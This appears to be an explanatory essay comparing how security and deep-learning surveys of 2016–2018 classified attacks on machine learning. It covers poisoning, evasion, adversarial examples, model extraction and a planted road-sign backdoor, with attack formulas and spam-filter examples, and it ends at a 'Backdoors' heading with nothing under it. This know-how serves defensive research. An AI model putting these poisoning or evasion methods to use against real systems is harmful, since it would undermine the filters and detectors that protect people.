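# How surveys of 2016–2018 reorganized the classification of attacks on machine learning

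## Attack categories before deep learning, 2004–2014

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against them. Between 2016 and 2018, several surveys, most of them concerned with deep neural networks, tried to classify these attacks. Many of the terms the surveys kept, renamed or dropped were by then about ten years old and came from security researchers who usually studied attacks on spam filters and network intrusion detectors.

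### Training a spam filter, and attacking it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, which is called ham in the literature. During training, a learning algorithm sets the filter's internal numbers, its parameters, to fit emails that are already correctly labeled. At test time, the trained filter labels new mail.

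The early papers attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter, more than once. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, explain how it scores messages. Each word gets a raw score of s / (s + h), where s is the share of training spam that contains the word and h is the share of training ham (legitimate mail) that does. A word in 30% of the spam and 10% of the ham scores 0.75. The filter pulls the scores of rare words toward a preset value, then combines the most informative scores in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. Its owner retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, as spam changes.

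The literature treats the hostile class as "positive", so a spam filter's false negatives are spam messages it lets through, and its false positives are legitimate messages it blocks.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at test time so that the trained model misclassifies it. Spammers did this by misspelling words typical of spam and padding their messages with words from ordinary mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field, traces the academic study of evasion to papers of 2004 and 2005, which showed that a few well-chosen changes could fool a linear classifier (one that adds up a weight for each word) while leaving the message readable. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the resulting model makes errors the attacker wants. This can require little access. If a filter retrains on all the mail its owner receives,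 anyone can add to its training data by sending the owner mail.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model misclassify it. The term comes from later work on deep networks, but Biggio and Roli also apply it to the altered spam of 2004.

### The three axes

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed sorting attacks along three axes: influence, specificity and security violation. Its running example was an intrusion detector, which labels network traffic as normal or hostile. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) kept the axes and reworded some definitions.

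Influence describes whether an attack alters the training process. A causative attack does so through control over training data, while an exploratory attack does not. The description of exploratory attacks changed a little between the two papers. The 2006 paper emphasized discovering information about the learner, by probing it or through offline analysis, while the 2010 paper emphasized exploiting misclassifications, which is much closer to evasion.

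Both papers call specificity a spectrum, running from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, where any input from a broad class would serve the attacker's purpose.

The security violation is harder to define because the meaning of an availability attack changed. Both papers define an integrity attack as one that gets hostile inputs past the classifier as false negatives. For an availability attack, Barreno and colleagues in 2006 required so many errors, "both false negatives and false positives", that the system becomes effectively unusable. By 2010 the definition was an attack that causes denial of service, "usually via false positives", and Nelson and colleagues had already omitted "usually". Suppose an attacker poisons a spam filter until its labels are no better than coin flips. Under the 2006 wording, this is only an availability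 attack. Under the later wording, it violates availability where it blocks good mail and integrity where it lets spam in. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) printed both definitions a few lines apart, without comment.

Barreno and colleagues also used the axes to define a game between attacker and defender. The defender picks a learning algorithm. The attacker picks a procedure for generating the test data and, in a causative attack, a second procedure for tampering with the training data. The algorithm then trains a classifier, which labels the test data, and a cost function penalizes the defender for the errors. The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has, while the other axes affect the costs. These are concentrated on false negatives in an integrity attack, on false positives in an availability attack, and on a few inputs in a targeted attack.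 A causative attacker in this game can also act at test time, so the two kinds of influence do not divide attacks cleanly into training-time and test-time ones.

### One spam attack for each cell

Each of the three axes has two values, so there are eight kinds of attack. The examples below follow Barreno and colleagues, except the rival's bid, which comes from Nelson and colleagues.

| Influence | Violation | Specificity | Attack on the filter |
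|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Integrity | Targeted | Ahead of one planned spam, the attacker sends harmless mail made of the same words, and the filter learns to accept them |
| Causative | Integrity | Indiscriminate | The same, but the attacker has many variants of the spam ready and needs only one to pass |
| Causative | Availability | Targeted | A bidder for a contract sends spam full of a rival's company and product names, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid |
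| Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate | The attacker sends spam that contains a whole dictionary, and the filter starts to block ordinary mail |
| Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted | The attacker misspells and pads one particular spam until it passes |
| Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate | The attacker alters several different spams and sends whichever passes |
| Exploratory | Availability | Targeted | The attacker sends out spam with the victim's address as the sender, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |
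| Exploratory | Availability | Indiscriminate | The same, against any of several inboxes in an organization |

Exploratory availability attacks fit awkwardly in the taxonomy. When replies and bounces flood an inbox, the filter is right to deliver them because they are not spam. Barreno and colleagues concede that such attacks on a learning component are uncommon, and suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has better options. The only published work they could place in this category concerned systems that do not learn. In 2006 they had listed only one attack here, which was to find a set of points that the learner misclassifies. They also suggest that an attacker could forge intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate machine, so that a prevention system blocks that machine, or could send mail full of images to a filter whose image analysis is slow.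 The forged intrusions are probably the best fit, since the classifier's own decision causes the damage. "Targeted" also has a different meaning in this category. An attacker cannot aim a flood of replies at one message, so the target is a person.

Causative integrity attacks on spam filters are hard to carry out. To make a filter accept spam, the attacker needs spam-like words in training mail labeled ham, but mail from spammers normally ends up labeled spam. Huang and colleagues judged integrity attacks that depend on such mislabeling unrealistic for SpamBayes. The example in the table avoids the need for mislabeling by using mail that really is harmless. A sales pitch for a watch becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which contains the same words but sells nothing. The filter must still retrain before the campaign starts, and words such as "Viagra" may be too strongly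 associated with spam for the attack to change how the filter treats them.

Examples of this category are easy to find outside spam filtering. Huang and colleagues describe a detector that learns normal network traffic patterns from unlabeled data. When an attacker added junk traffic during training, raising average traffic on the network's links by 10%, the share of later denial-of-service attacks that escaped detection rose from 3.67% to 28%.

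The Berkeley group's own experiments were on causative availability attacks. In the tests by Nelson and colleagues, adding 101 dictionary emails to a training set of 10,000 was enough to make the filter useless to most people. These emails were very long. When such emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other training mail. Although this is classed as an availability attack, it often has an integrity motive, since a spammer may ruin the filter so that the victim switches it off and sees the spam. The definitions do not make clear whether the axis records the immediate damage or the attacker's final goal.

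When Barreno and colleagues sorted the existing literature into their table, specificity did not separate the work on causative attacks, because the same papers appeared in both the targeted and indiscriminate rows. But specificity did affect how well one defense worked. The group tried a method that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects any message that noticeably lowers accuracy on a set of known emails. It caught every dictionary attack email. Against the attack on a single expected message, it caught 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew them all, since the damage hardly showed up in other mail.

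### Privacy, and a model of the attacker

In 2011, Huang and colleagues added a third type of security violation, the privacy violation, in which the attacker obtains information from the learner and so compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. The 2006 scheme already included attackers who probed a classifier for information, but it treated the information as a means to a later attack rather than as the harm itself. Privacy violations can occur with either kind of influence: an attacker can query a released model about its training data, or plant training examples that make it leak more about the others. Huang and colleagues discuss privacy violations in a separate section because they consider them different in kind, unrelated to false negatives or false positives.

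The standard of protection they discuss is differential privacy. A randomized procedure meets it at level ε if, for any two databases that differ in one row, the probability of each possible output differs by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, even an attacker who knows every row but one learns very little about the remaining row from a limited number of queries.

The same paper takes up what an attacker knows and can change, outside the three axes. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, built these matters into a single model with three parts:

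- The attacker's goal takes in the old security violation, now including privacy, and the old specificity.
- The attacker's knowledge covers the training data, the features (for a spam filter, the words it checks for), the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the classifier gives.
- The attacker's capability takes in the old influence axis, and adds how many samples the attacker controls, which features they can alter and by how much, and whether they can shift the proportion of each class in the data.

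Once a designer has filled in the model, the best attack is the solution to an optimization problem. The paper's example is a linear spam filter. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i is in the message and 0 if not, and let wᵢ be the word's weight. The message passes as legitimate when the sum of all the wᵢxᵢ, plus a constant, is below zero. The attacker knows the weights and may change at most n words. The best strategy is to go through the words in decreasing order of absolute weight, adding absent words with negative weights and disguising present words with positive weights, until the n changes run out.

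Biggio and colleagues tested this attack on two types of linear classifier with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words, using 10,000 emails for training and 10,000 for testing. Changing between 30 and 50 words, depending on the classifier, reduced detection to zero, even when the filter was allowed to block up to a tenth of legitimate mail. The older axes put this attack in the same category as a spammer's blind guess at which words to misspell, since both are exploratory, indiscriminate integrity attacks. The 2014 model separates them by what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change.

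The approach also extended beyond linear filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked neural networks and support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes. They used gradients, which show how a classifier's output responds to small changes in the input. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reported that an attacker without the details of the target could still evade it reliably by training a surrogate model on similar data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) assumed that the attacker knew the training data, which the paper calls generally unrealistic but defends as a worst case.

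### Deep networks

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported a similar result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make a deep network assign that label, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. The changes also carried over between models. Handwritten digits altered to fool one network fooled a second, trained on separate data, 5.9% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the changes by more than half, the figure rose to 43%, against under 3% for random noise of the same size. They named the altered images "adversarial examples" and presented them as a puzzle about how networks generalize, without describing an attacker. The paper's thirteen references are all to work in machine learning and computer vision, with none to the security literature.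 This result, on image-recognition systems that the field was then watching closely, drew many researchers to the subject. Biggio and Roli count more than 150 papers in two years and complain that the new work kept rediscovering known phenomena. Readers who came to the subject this way had little occasion to meet the terms "causative" and "exploratory". The older definitions would have needed broadening in any case. Several of the altered photographs were labeled "ostrich", and because there was no hostile class among the labels, that error is neither a false negative nor a false positive in the sense Barreno and colleagues had in mind.

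## The main surveys of 2016–2018 and how each is organized

Four surveys, written by researchers in computer security, pattern recognition, deep learning and computer vision, account for most of the reclassification. They defined the scope of the subject differently, so an attack that clearly fits one scheme can have no category in another.

### The SoK: a threat model for the whole system

Computer-security conferences publish surveys called "systematizations of knowledge", or SoKs, which organize an existing literature. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) wrote one for machine learning, *SoK*. They complained that researchers in machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation were studying attacks without a shared vocabulary. They offered a common frame, the threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They posted a preprint in November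 2016 and published a revised version at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2018.

The 2018 version by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues has the widest scope of the four surveys. It covers attacks during and after training, the theft of models and personal data, fairness, and accountability, in the sense of explaining why a model gave a particular output. Most of its examples are classifiers.

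Papernot and colleagues start with the attack surface, the places where an attacker can interfere with a system. In a car that reads traffic signs, a camera photographs the sign, software turns the photograph into an array of numbers, the model assigns a probability to each type of sign, and the car brakes or drives on. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps, for instance by altering the sign itself. Papernot and colleagues present this approach as a departure from earlier work, which in their view had looked at learning algorithms in isolation. They overstate the contrast a little, because Barreno and colleagues had already counted as an attack the case where an inbox fills up with bounced mail even though the filter works correctly.

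The survey then ranks the attacker's capabilities by strength. During training, the weakest attacker can only read the data. A stronger one can add examples, a still stronger one can edit existing examples, and the strongest can tamper with the learning algorithm itself. The attacker's goal may be to breach confidentiality, integrity, availability or privacy.

After describing its threat model, the survey divides attacks into those on training and those at "inference", its term for test time. It sorts the inference attacks in a grid. The rows show what the attacker knows about the model and whether they can feed it inputs directly or only through the pipeline, for example by holding something up to a camera. The columns show the attacker's goal, from causing any wrong prediction to extracting the model.

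Papernot and colleagues give no grid for training attacks. They treat secrecy during training as a matter of ordinary access control and do not discuss it, so their classification omits an attack that Huang and colleagues had described, in which the attacker plants training examples to make a model leak more about the others.

### What changed in the SoK between 2016 and 2018

The survey added a trust model, which names four kinds of people around a deployed system. Suppose an organization installs a login service that recognizes faces. The organization is the data owner, the company that wrote the software is the system provider, and the employees who log in are the consumers. Outsiders are anyone else who has access to the system or can influence its inputs. Each group is classed as trusted, untrusted, or trusted only for certain actions.

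The trust model helps most in classifying the attacker's goals. An owner who distrusts a model's users worries that they will copy the model, which is a breach of confidentiality, while users who distrust one another worry that one of them will extract another's data, which is a breach of privacy. Papernot and colleagues explicitly use the trust model to distinguish confidentiality from privacy.

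Otherwise it does little to classify attacks. The survey does not recommend a particular trust model, and its grid does not record who the attacker is, so a dishonest engineer at the software company and a stranger who has stolen the model's parameters appear in the same row.

The largest cut was the learning theory. In the preprint, Papernot and colleagues interpreted attacks and defenses using the "probably approximately correct" model, a mathematical account of when a program that has learned from a sample will do well on new data. They ended with a "no free lunch" theorem about the tension between accuracy and robustness. The published version omits both, although its abstract still calls for a theory of this kind. The published title also omits the words "Towards the Science of".

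A smaller revision concerns an attacker who probes a model to find out how it works. The preprint classifies this under privacy, while the 2018 version calls it a confidentiality attack.

### Wild Patterns: three rules for a designer

Biggio and Roli came to the subject from pattern recognition. Both worked at the University of Cagliari and the company Pluribus One, and Biggio was first author of several of the attack papers of 2012–2014. They posted *Wild Patterns* in December 2017 and published it in the journal *Pattern Recognition* the next year. They wanted to connect research on spam and malware with newer research on deep networks, and to correct what they saw as misconceptions about how to test a system's security. *Wild Patterns* covers evasion and poisoning of supervised learning, in which the training data are labeled. It mentions privacy attacks but refers the reader elsewhere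 for details.

Biggio and Roli arrange the material under three rules: know your adversary, be proactive, and protect yourself. They base their reasoning on the history of computer security, with spam as the example. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added noise to the images, much as websites distort letters to keep out bots. Because a designer who waits for each new attack is always behind, Biggio and Roli want the designer to describe the attacker in advance, simulate the attacker's best options before the system goes into use, and add defenses where the simulation shows a need.

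The classification itself sits under the first rule. It is the 2014 model of goal, knowledge and capability with some additions, and it still has a place for the 2006 terms "causative" and "exploratory". Biggio and Roli write the attacker's optimization problem in a general form:

D* = the D′ in Φ(D) that maximizes A(D′, θ)

Here D is the set of samples the attacker starts with, and Φ(D) contains every modified version of them that the attacker can produce. θ stands for what the attacker knows, and A measures how well the attack works. In an evasion attack that accepts any wrong answer, A is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the right one. In a poisoning attack meant to cause as many errors as possible, A is the error on clean data of a classifier trained on the poisoned data. Poisoning takes much more computation than evasion because the attacker has to retrain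 the classifier repeatedly while improving the poisoned samples.

The categories therefore have a practical use that the other surveys' categories mostly lack, because when the designer changes an entry, the attack to simulate also changes. However, attacks that fit the formula less well get less attention. For example, Biggio and Roli list privacy among the attacker's goals but never write out an objective function A for it.

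### The Yuan survey: adversarial examples only

Yuan, He and colleagues, at a deep-learning center at the University of Florida, posted *Adversarial Examples* in December 2017. They reviewed papers up to November of that year, though a later revision cites a few from 2018. They aimed to collect the methods for making adversarial examples, compare them in one taxonomy, and review applications and countermeasures.

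Yuan and colleagues cover only attacks that occur at test time, target a deep neural network, and harm integrity. They leave out poisoning for lack of space. They say the SoK by Papernot and colleagues inspired this threat model, but they use it differently. The SoK classifies attacks by stage and type of harm, while Yuan and colleagues use these properties to decide which attacks to include. They worked from the SoK's preprint and credit it with the "no free lunch" theorem, which does not appear in the 2018 version.

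Within those limits, the taxonomy has three dimensions:

- The threat model covers whether the error is a false positive or a false negative, what the attacker knows, whether the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and whether the method computes its change in one step or many.
- The perturbation, meaning the difference between the original input and the altered one, covers whether one change serves for many inputs, how the method keeps the change small, and how its authors measure it.
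- The benchmark covers the datasets and the models on which researchers tested the attack.

The benchmark dimension exists because researchers had been testing on different datasets and models, which makes it hard to compare attacks or tell whether a weakness lies in the data or the model.

Yuan and colleagues describe the attack methods under fifteen headings and list them all in one table. A second table covers attacks on other tasks, such as malware detection and reading comprehension. The scheme fits these attacks less well, and more than half of the entries for how to measure the perturbation are "N/A". The size of a change is much easier to define for pixels than for a PDF file or a paragraph.

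### The Akhtar–Mian survey: laboratory and real world

Akhtar and Mian, of the University of Western Australia, wrote *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) for a wider readership than their own field of computer vision. They submitted it in August 2017 and posted it in January 2018. They call it the first comprehensive survey of its subject. That claim holds only if "in Computer Vision" is read strictly, because Yuan and colleagues had posted their survey a month earlier and dealt mainly with images.

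Akhtar and Mian begin with a glossary rather than a threat model. They then cover attacks in "laboratory settings", attacks in the real world, explanations of why adversarial examples exist, and defenses. They divide the laboratory attacks into those on image classification and those on other tasks, and present them roughly by date. A summary table lists six attributes for each of twelve attacks, including strength, which Akhtar and Mian rate in asterisks based on their impression of the literature.

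Some researchers had played down adversarial examples as a curiosity, and Akhtar and Mian wrote the chapter on real-world attacks "to help settle the debate". Their evidence includes printed images that still fooled a classifier when photographed with a phone, altered road signs, and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier classified as a rifle. It also includes remote attacks on image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which misclassified between 84% and 96% of the altered inputs.

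The real-world chapter works well for persuading skeptics, but it is a loose category. The survey's stated rule is to divide attacks by the conditions under which the original researchers tested them, yet the chapter opens with digital alterations of face photographs, some of them tested on a standard dataset. The survey includes them there because face recognition is a major problem in its own right.

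The section on road signs also includes a training-time attack, in which someone who trains a network for a customer plants a hidden flaw in it. The resulting sign classifier works normally, except that it classifies a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit sign. Biggio and Roli classify this attack as poisoning. Akhtar and Mian do not classify attacks by stage, so they group it with test-time attacks on road signs.

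### Other works of 2018

Several other works of 2018 cover similar ground. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty et al., 2018) follows the SoK's sequence of attack surface, capabilities and goals. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban et al., 2018) covers methods of attack and defense but gives more space to the competing explanations of why adversarial examples exist. The survey of security threats by Liu et al. (2018), subtitled "A Data Driven View", divides the threats between the training phase and the testing phase. The textbook *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu, 2018) uses a similar split between attacks on a model's decisions and poisoning of its training data.

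### The four schemes side by side

| Survey | Stage | Goal | Knowledge | Perturbation | Test conditions | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Training or inference, and point in the pipeline | Confidentiality, integrity, availability, privacy; any wrong output or a chosen one | White-box or black-box, with subdivisions | No axis | No axis | By aim: robustness, privacy, fairness and accountability |
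| Biggio and Roli | Causative or exploratory | Security violation, attack specificity, error specificity | Perfect, limited or zero | A limit on the attacker's capability | No axis | Reactive or proactive |
| Yuan and colleagues | Test time only | Integrity only; false positive or false negative; targeted or not | White-box or black-box | Scope, limitation, measurement | Dataset and model | Reactive or proactive |
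| Akhtar and Mian | No axis | Targeted or not | White-box or black-box | One image or universal; type of norm; one step or many | Laboratory or real world | By what changes: training or input, the network, or an add-on |

The attacker's knowledge is the only axis on which all four surveys distinguish attacks in roughly the same terms. The two surveys by security researchers describe an attack's stage and goal most fully. The two that cover only deep learning give the most detail on the perturbation and the test conditions, which a researcher needs to know to rerun an experiment.

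The surveys contain little criticism of one another. Yuan and colleagues call the SoK comprehensive and claim only to cover adversarial examples in more detail. They are more critical of Barreno and colleagues, whose work they describe as mainly about two-class problems.

The sharpest remarks come from Biggio and Roli, who use a footnote to reject a use of the word "targeted" that they consider confusing. The footnote is about a 2016 attack paper that Papernot and McDaniel wrote with others, not the SoK. Biggio and Roli also call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They think it more reasonable to assume that an attacker will try to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, within the limits on what the attacker can change. This bears on Yuan and colleagues, who call small perturbation "a fundamental premise" of adversarial examples,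 but the two surveys came out in the same month, so neither was likely answering the other.

### One attack in four schemes

Sharif and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed a pattern on eyeglass frames so that a face-recognition network would identify the wearer as someone else. According to Yuan and colleagues, Sharif's group searched for the pattern with the method Szegedy and colleagues had used for whole images, but allowed changes only in the area the frames cover. The group also penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce well and looked for a single pattern that would work across a set of face photographs.

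The attack has two versions. In dodging, the wearer wants the system to identify them as any other person, and this worked more than 80% of the time. In impersonation, the wearer wants to be identified as one particular person, and success depended on who that person was.

Papernot and colleagues themselves list the eyeglass frames in their grid as a white-box integrity attack at inference, in the row for attackers who can reach the model only through the pipeline. The frames appear in two columns, one for attacks that seek any wrong output and one for attacks that seek a chosen output. The row reflects the practical difficulty well, since the wearer cannot set pixel values and can only show something to a camera. But the grid has no place to record that the pattern covers only the frames, or that one pattern has to work in many photographs.

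Biggio and Roli cite the frames only in passing, as a case where the attacker changes one region of an image. Their model gives each pixel a lower and an upper bound. For pixels outside the frames, both bounds equal the original value, so those pixels cannot change. In their model, the white-box version is an exploratory attack on integrity with perfect knowledge. It seeks any error when dodging and a specific error when impersonating.

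Attack specificity is harder to determine. Both versions are targeted in that the wearer cares about photographs of one face. But Biggio and Roli also explain "targeted" as aiming at a given user of the system, and only impersonation clearly does that. The model also has no separate entry for the printer and the camera. A designer could include them in the limits on what the attacker can change, but would have to remember to do so.

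Yuan and colleagues fill in the most boxes. They record the frames as an iterative attack, both white-box and black-box, both targeted and non-targeted, and they name the dataset and the network. Two of the entries fit poorly:

- **Scope.** They list the perturbation as "universal", which they define as one change for a whole dataset. Frames that disguise one wearer in many photographs fall somewhere between that and a change made for a single image.
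- **Measurement.** They give "total variation", which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. It shows how smooth the pattern is, and says nothing about how far the altered face is from the original. Anyone can see the glasses, so what matters to the wearer is whether they look like ordinary glasses, and the scheme has no entry for that.

They also list the frames as a false negative, while Papernot and colleagues cite the same work as an example of inducing false positives. Both can be right, depending on what "positive" means. An impersonator who gets past a login system is a false positive if "positive" means that the system has found a match, but a false negative under the spam-filter convention, where the hostile class is positive. For images, Yuan and colleagues use a third definition, in which a false negative is a picture that people can recognize and the network cannot.

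Akhtar and Mian do not describe the printed glasses made by Sharif and colleagues, and they mostly refer the reader elsewhere for attacks on face recognition. Under their scheme, the glasses would belong in the real-world chapter, near the road signs. But Sharif and colleagues first developed the method on digital images, which would count as laboratory work, so their paper would fall into both categories. The summary table lists knowledge, target and norm only for attacks in the laboratory chapter, so the glasses would get a paragraph of description but no entry in the table.

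## Stage of attack: training, test time and the data pipeline

The influence axis of 2006 classified attacks by whether they alter training. By 2018, Papernot and colleagues were instead classifying them by when they happen, during training or at test time. Either criterion gives the same result for a dictionary attack on a spam filter, or for an altered photograph of a road sign. The results can differ when an attacker plants a flaw in training and triggers it later, or when a model keeps learning while people use it.

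### The pipeline

Papernot and colleagues make training versus inference their main division. Inference, in their definition, begins once training is complete and the model's parameters no longer change. They describe a system at this stage as a pipeline that runs from the physical world through the model and back to the physical world, and give two examples:

| Point in the pipeline | Car that reads traffic signs | Network intrusion detector |
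|---|---|---|
| Object or event | Traffic sign | Hostile network traffic |
| Sensor | Camera | Packet sniffer on a network card |
| Digital data | JPEG image | Record of the captured packets |
| Model's input | Array of numbers between 0 and 1 | Packet headers and data about each connection |
| Model's output | Probability of each type of sign | Probability of an attack |
| Action | The car brakes | The system shuts down infrastructure |

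Attackers of the same system can see different parts of this pipeline. An insider may have the detection model, while a weaker eavesdropper sees only the captured packets.

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of how network events become data that a learner can use. The pipeline makes that step part of the classification of attacks. This matters because an attacker who can reach only the start of the pipeline needs a change that survives the later steps. For instance, the printed images that fooled a classifier through a phone camera had to withstand blurring and changes in contrast. Papernot and colleagues conclude that physical attacks often need larger perturbations than digital ones.

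The same difficulty arises in training. The program Polygraph learned to recognize computer worms by breaking samples of their traffic into short strings, called tokens, and finding which tokens identified a worm. Perdisci and colleagues could not edit the tokens, so they added noise to the worm traffic. Polygraph then built its signatures from tokens unrelated to the worm's behavior. Papernot and colleagues call this indirect poisoning, as opposed to direct poisoning of the processed data.

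Where in the pipeline an attack occurs is therefore a separate question from whether it occurs at training or test time. The SoK's grid of inference attacks separates attackers who can feed inputs directly to the model from those who must go through the pipeline, but it has no row for an attacker who tampers only with the model's output, for example by blocking the signal to the brakes. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless count the output as part of the attack surface.

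### What an attacker can do during training

Papernot and colleagues name the four training capabilities in their ranking read, injection, modification and logic corruption.

An attacker who can read some of the training data, or even a summary of it, can use it to train a surrogate model and test inputs on that model before sending them to the real system. This does not change the target's training. Under the 2006 definition it is an exploratory attack, since Barreno and colleagues named offline analysis as an exploratory technique. Papernot and colleagues list it under training because the attacker gets access at that stage.

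Injection means adding examples, as a spammer does by mailing a filter's owner, and modification means editing existing ones. Some attackers can change only the labels. In one experiment by Biggio and colleagues, flipping about 40% of the labels at random was enough to degrade a support vector machine. Papernot and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to models with many classes, because a flipped label is always the opposite of the right one when there are only two classes. An attacker who can also change the inputs has more options, but the published attacks of this kind assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training set.

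Logic corruption means tampering with the learning algorithm, perhaps by colluding with whoever runs the training. Such an attacker controls the model and is very hard to defend against. Logic corruption extends the older axis, because Barreno and colleagues had defined causative attacks as working through the training data.

The ranking is rough, since a stronger capability does not always include the weaker ones. For example, a spammer can inject messages into a filter's training set without being able to read anyone's mail. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) reuses the ranking and describes the injecting attacker as having no access to the existing training data.

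### One formula for evasion and poisoning

Biggio and Roli keep the older axis, under the name "attack influence", as part of the attacker's capability. An attack is causative if the attacker can manipulate both training and test data, and exploratory if they can manipulate only test data. Biggio and Roli note that these attacks are more commonly called poisoning and evasion, respectively.

Treating "poisoning" as a synonym for "causative" and "evasion" as a synonym for "exploratory" loses some distinctions. In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* presented poisoning as one kind of causative attack, in which the attacker injects specially made points into the training data. "Evasion" is also narrower than "exploratory", since querying a model to copy it is exploratory but not evasion.

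The common formula for the two attacks, in which the attacker picks the modified samples D′ that maximize an objective A, takes a simple form for evasion. The attacker can work on one input x at a time. Let k be the true class and f_k(x′) the score that the trained model gives that class for the altered input x′. The attacker's problem is then:

maximize [highest f_l(x′) among the wrong classes l] − f_k(x′), with d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

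The condition limits the distance d between the original and the altered input to at most d_max. Each pixel must also stay within its lower and upper bounds. The model stays the same throughout.

In a poisoning attack, the model depends on what the attacker does, so the problem has two levels:

maximize over D′: L(D_val, w\*)

where w\* = the parameters w that minimize ℒ(D_tr ∪ D′, w)

In the second line, the victim trains as usual on clean data, D_tr, combined with the attacker's samples, D′, and the learning algorithm finds the parameters w\* that minimize the training objective ℒ. In the first line, the attacker chooses D′ to maximize the resulting model's loss L, a measure of error, on a separate set of clean data, D_val. An attacker who wants particular errors instead relabels D_val with the desired wrong answers and minimizes the loss on those labels.

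A very simple anomaly detector shows how the levels interact. Suppose it learns only the average of its training points and raises an alarm for anything too far from that average. If 99 clean points average 0 and the attacker adds one point at 1, the average moves to 0.01. The attacker can calculate the effect of each added point exactly and keep adding points until the detector accepts the hostile input. Kloft and Laskov attacked a detector of this type. Its training was so simple that they could find the best poisoning points by linear programming, a standard optimization method.

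For more complicated models, the attacker needs to know how w\* will shift when a poisoning point moves slightly. Biggio and Roli describe a shortcut that replaces the training problem with the equations its solution must satisfy. These equations give the gradient directly for models such as support vector machines, but for deep networks the calculation is unstable and takes too much computing power. Biggio, Roli and others had recently proposed computing the gradient by running the training procedure backward. The demonstration in *Wild Patterns* uses only 200 clean training samples and targets a simple classifier that tells apart the handwritten digits 0, 4 and 9.

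The formula shows what evasion and poisoning have in common, and a designer can use it to simulate either. But it still reflects the difference in stage, since only poisoning has the second level.

### A survey without training attacks

Yuan and colleagues, who leave out poisoning for lack of space, call it "another interesting topic" and cite six papers on it.

The omission removes the four causative categories of the 2006 scheme's eight, along with tampering with the learning algorithm or the finished model. Yuan and colleagues summarize all three of the older axes and promise to discuss them for deep learning, but their taxonomy has counterparts only for specificity and security violation. They justify the rule that attackers cannot modify the model by calling it a common assumption for online machine learning services. The assumption is reasonable for a service with a fixed model, but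 not for one that retrains on what its users send.

### The changing meaning of "exploratory"

Barreno and colleagues called any attack that does not interfere with training "exploratory". The SoK uses the word in two ways. In the introduction, Papernot and colleagues write that attackers use exploratory attacks to induce particular outputs and "oracle" attacks to extract the model. In the section on the attacker's capabilities, they call all attacks at inference exploratory, including those that only collect information about the model.

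The meaning of "oracle" also changes. Later in the same survey, the term describes any attacker who can query the model and see its answers. That attacker may want to copy the model, or to train a surrogate and use it to fool the original.

Chakraborty and colleagues list evasion, poisoning and exploratory attacks as three separate kinds. In an exploratory attack, the attacker queries the model to learn as much as possible about the learning algorithm and the training data. Their examples are model extraction, membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data) and model inversion (working back from a model's output to sensitive facts about a person). They therefore use "exploratory" only for attacks that gather information, and count altering an input to fool the model as evasion.

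| Where the word appears | Does "exploratory" cover altering an input to fool a model? | Does it cover querying a model to copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Yes | Yes |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Yes | Yes, as a step toward evasion |
| Papernot and colleagues, introduction | Yes | No, this is an "oracle" attack |
| Papernot and colleagues, capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Biggio and Roli | Yes | Yes by their definition, no if it means "evasion" |
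| Chakraborty and colleagues | No, this is "evasion" | Yes |

The introduction to the SoK and the survey by Chakraborty and colleagues, both from 2018, thus use the word in opposite senses. Chakraborty and colleagues also apply their own division inconsistently. Their chapter on exploratory attacks opens by describing inputs that a learner wrongly accepts as legitimate, which is evasion. They also classify as evasion an attack on collaborative learning, in which several parties train a model together, although their introduction describes the result of that attack as a threat to privacy.

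Some later work doesn't use the term "exploratory". *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2019 draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists "evasion", "oracle" and "poisoning" among its keywords, but not "exploratory".

### Backdoors: planted in training, triggered at test time

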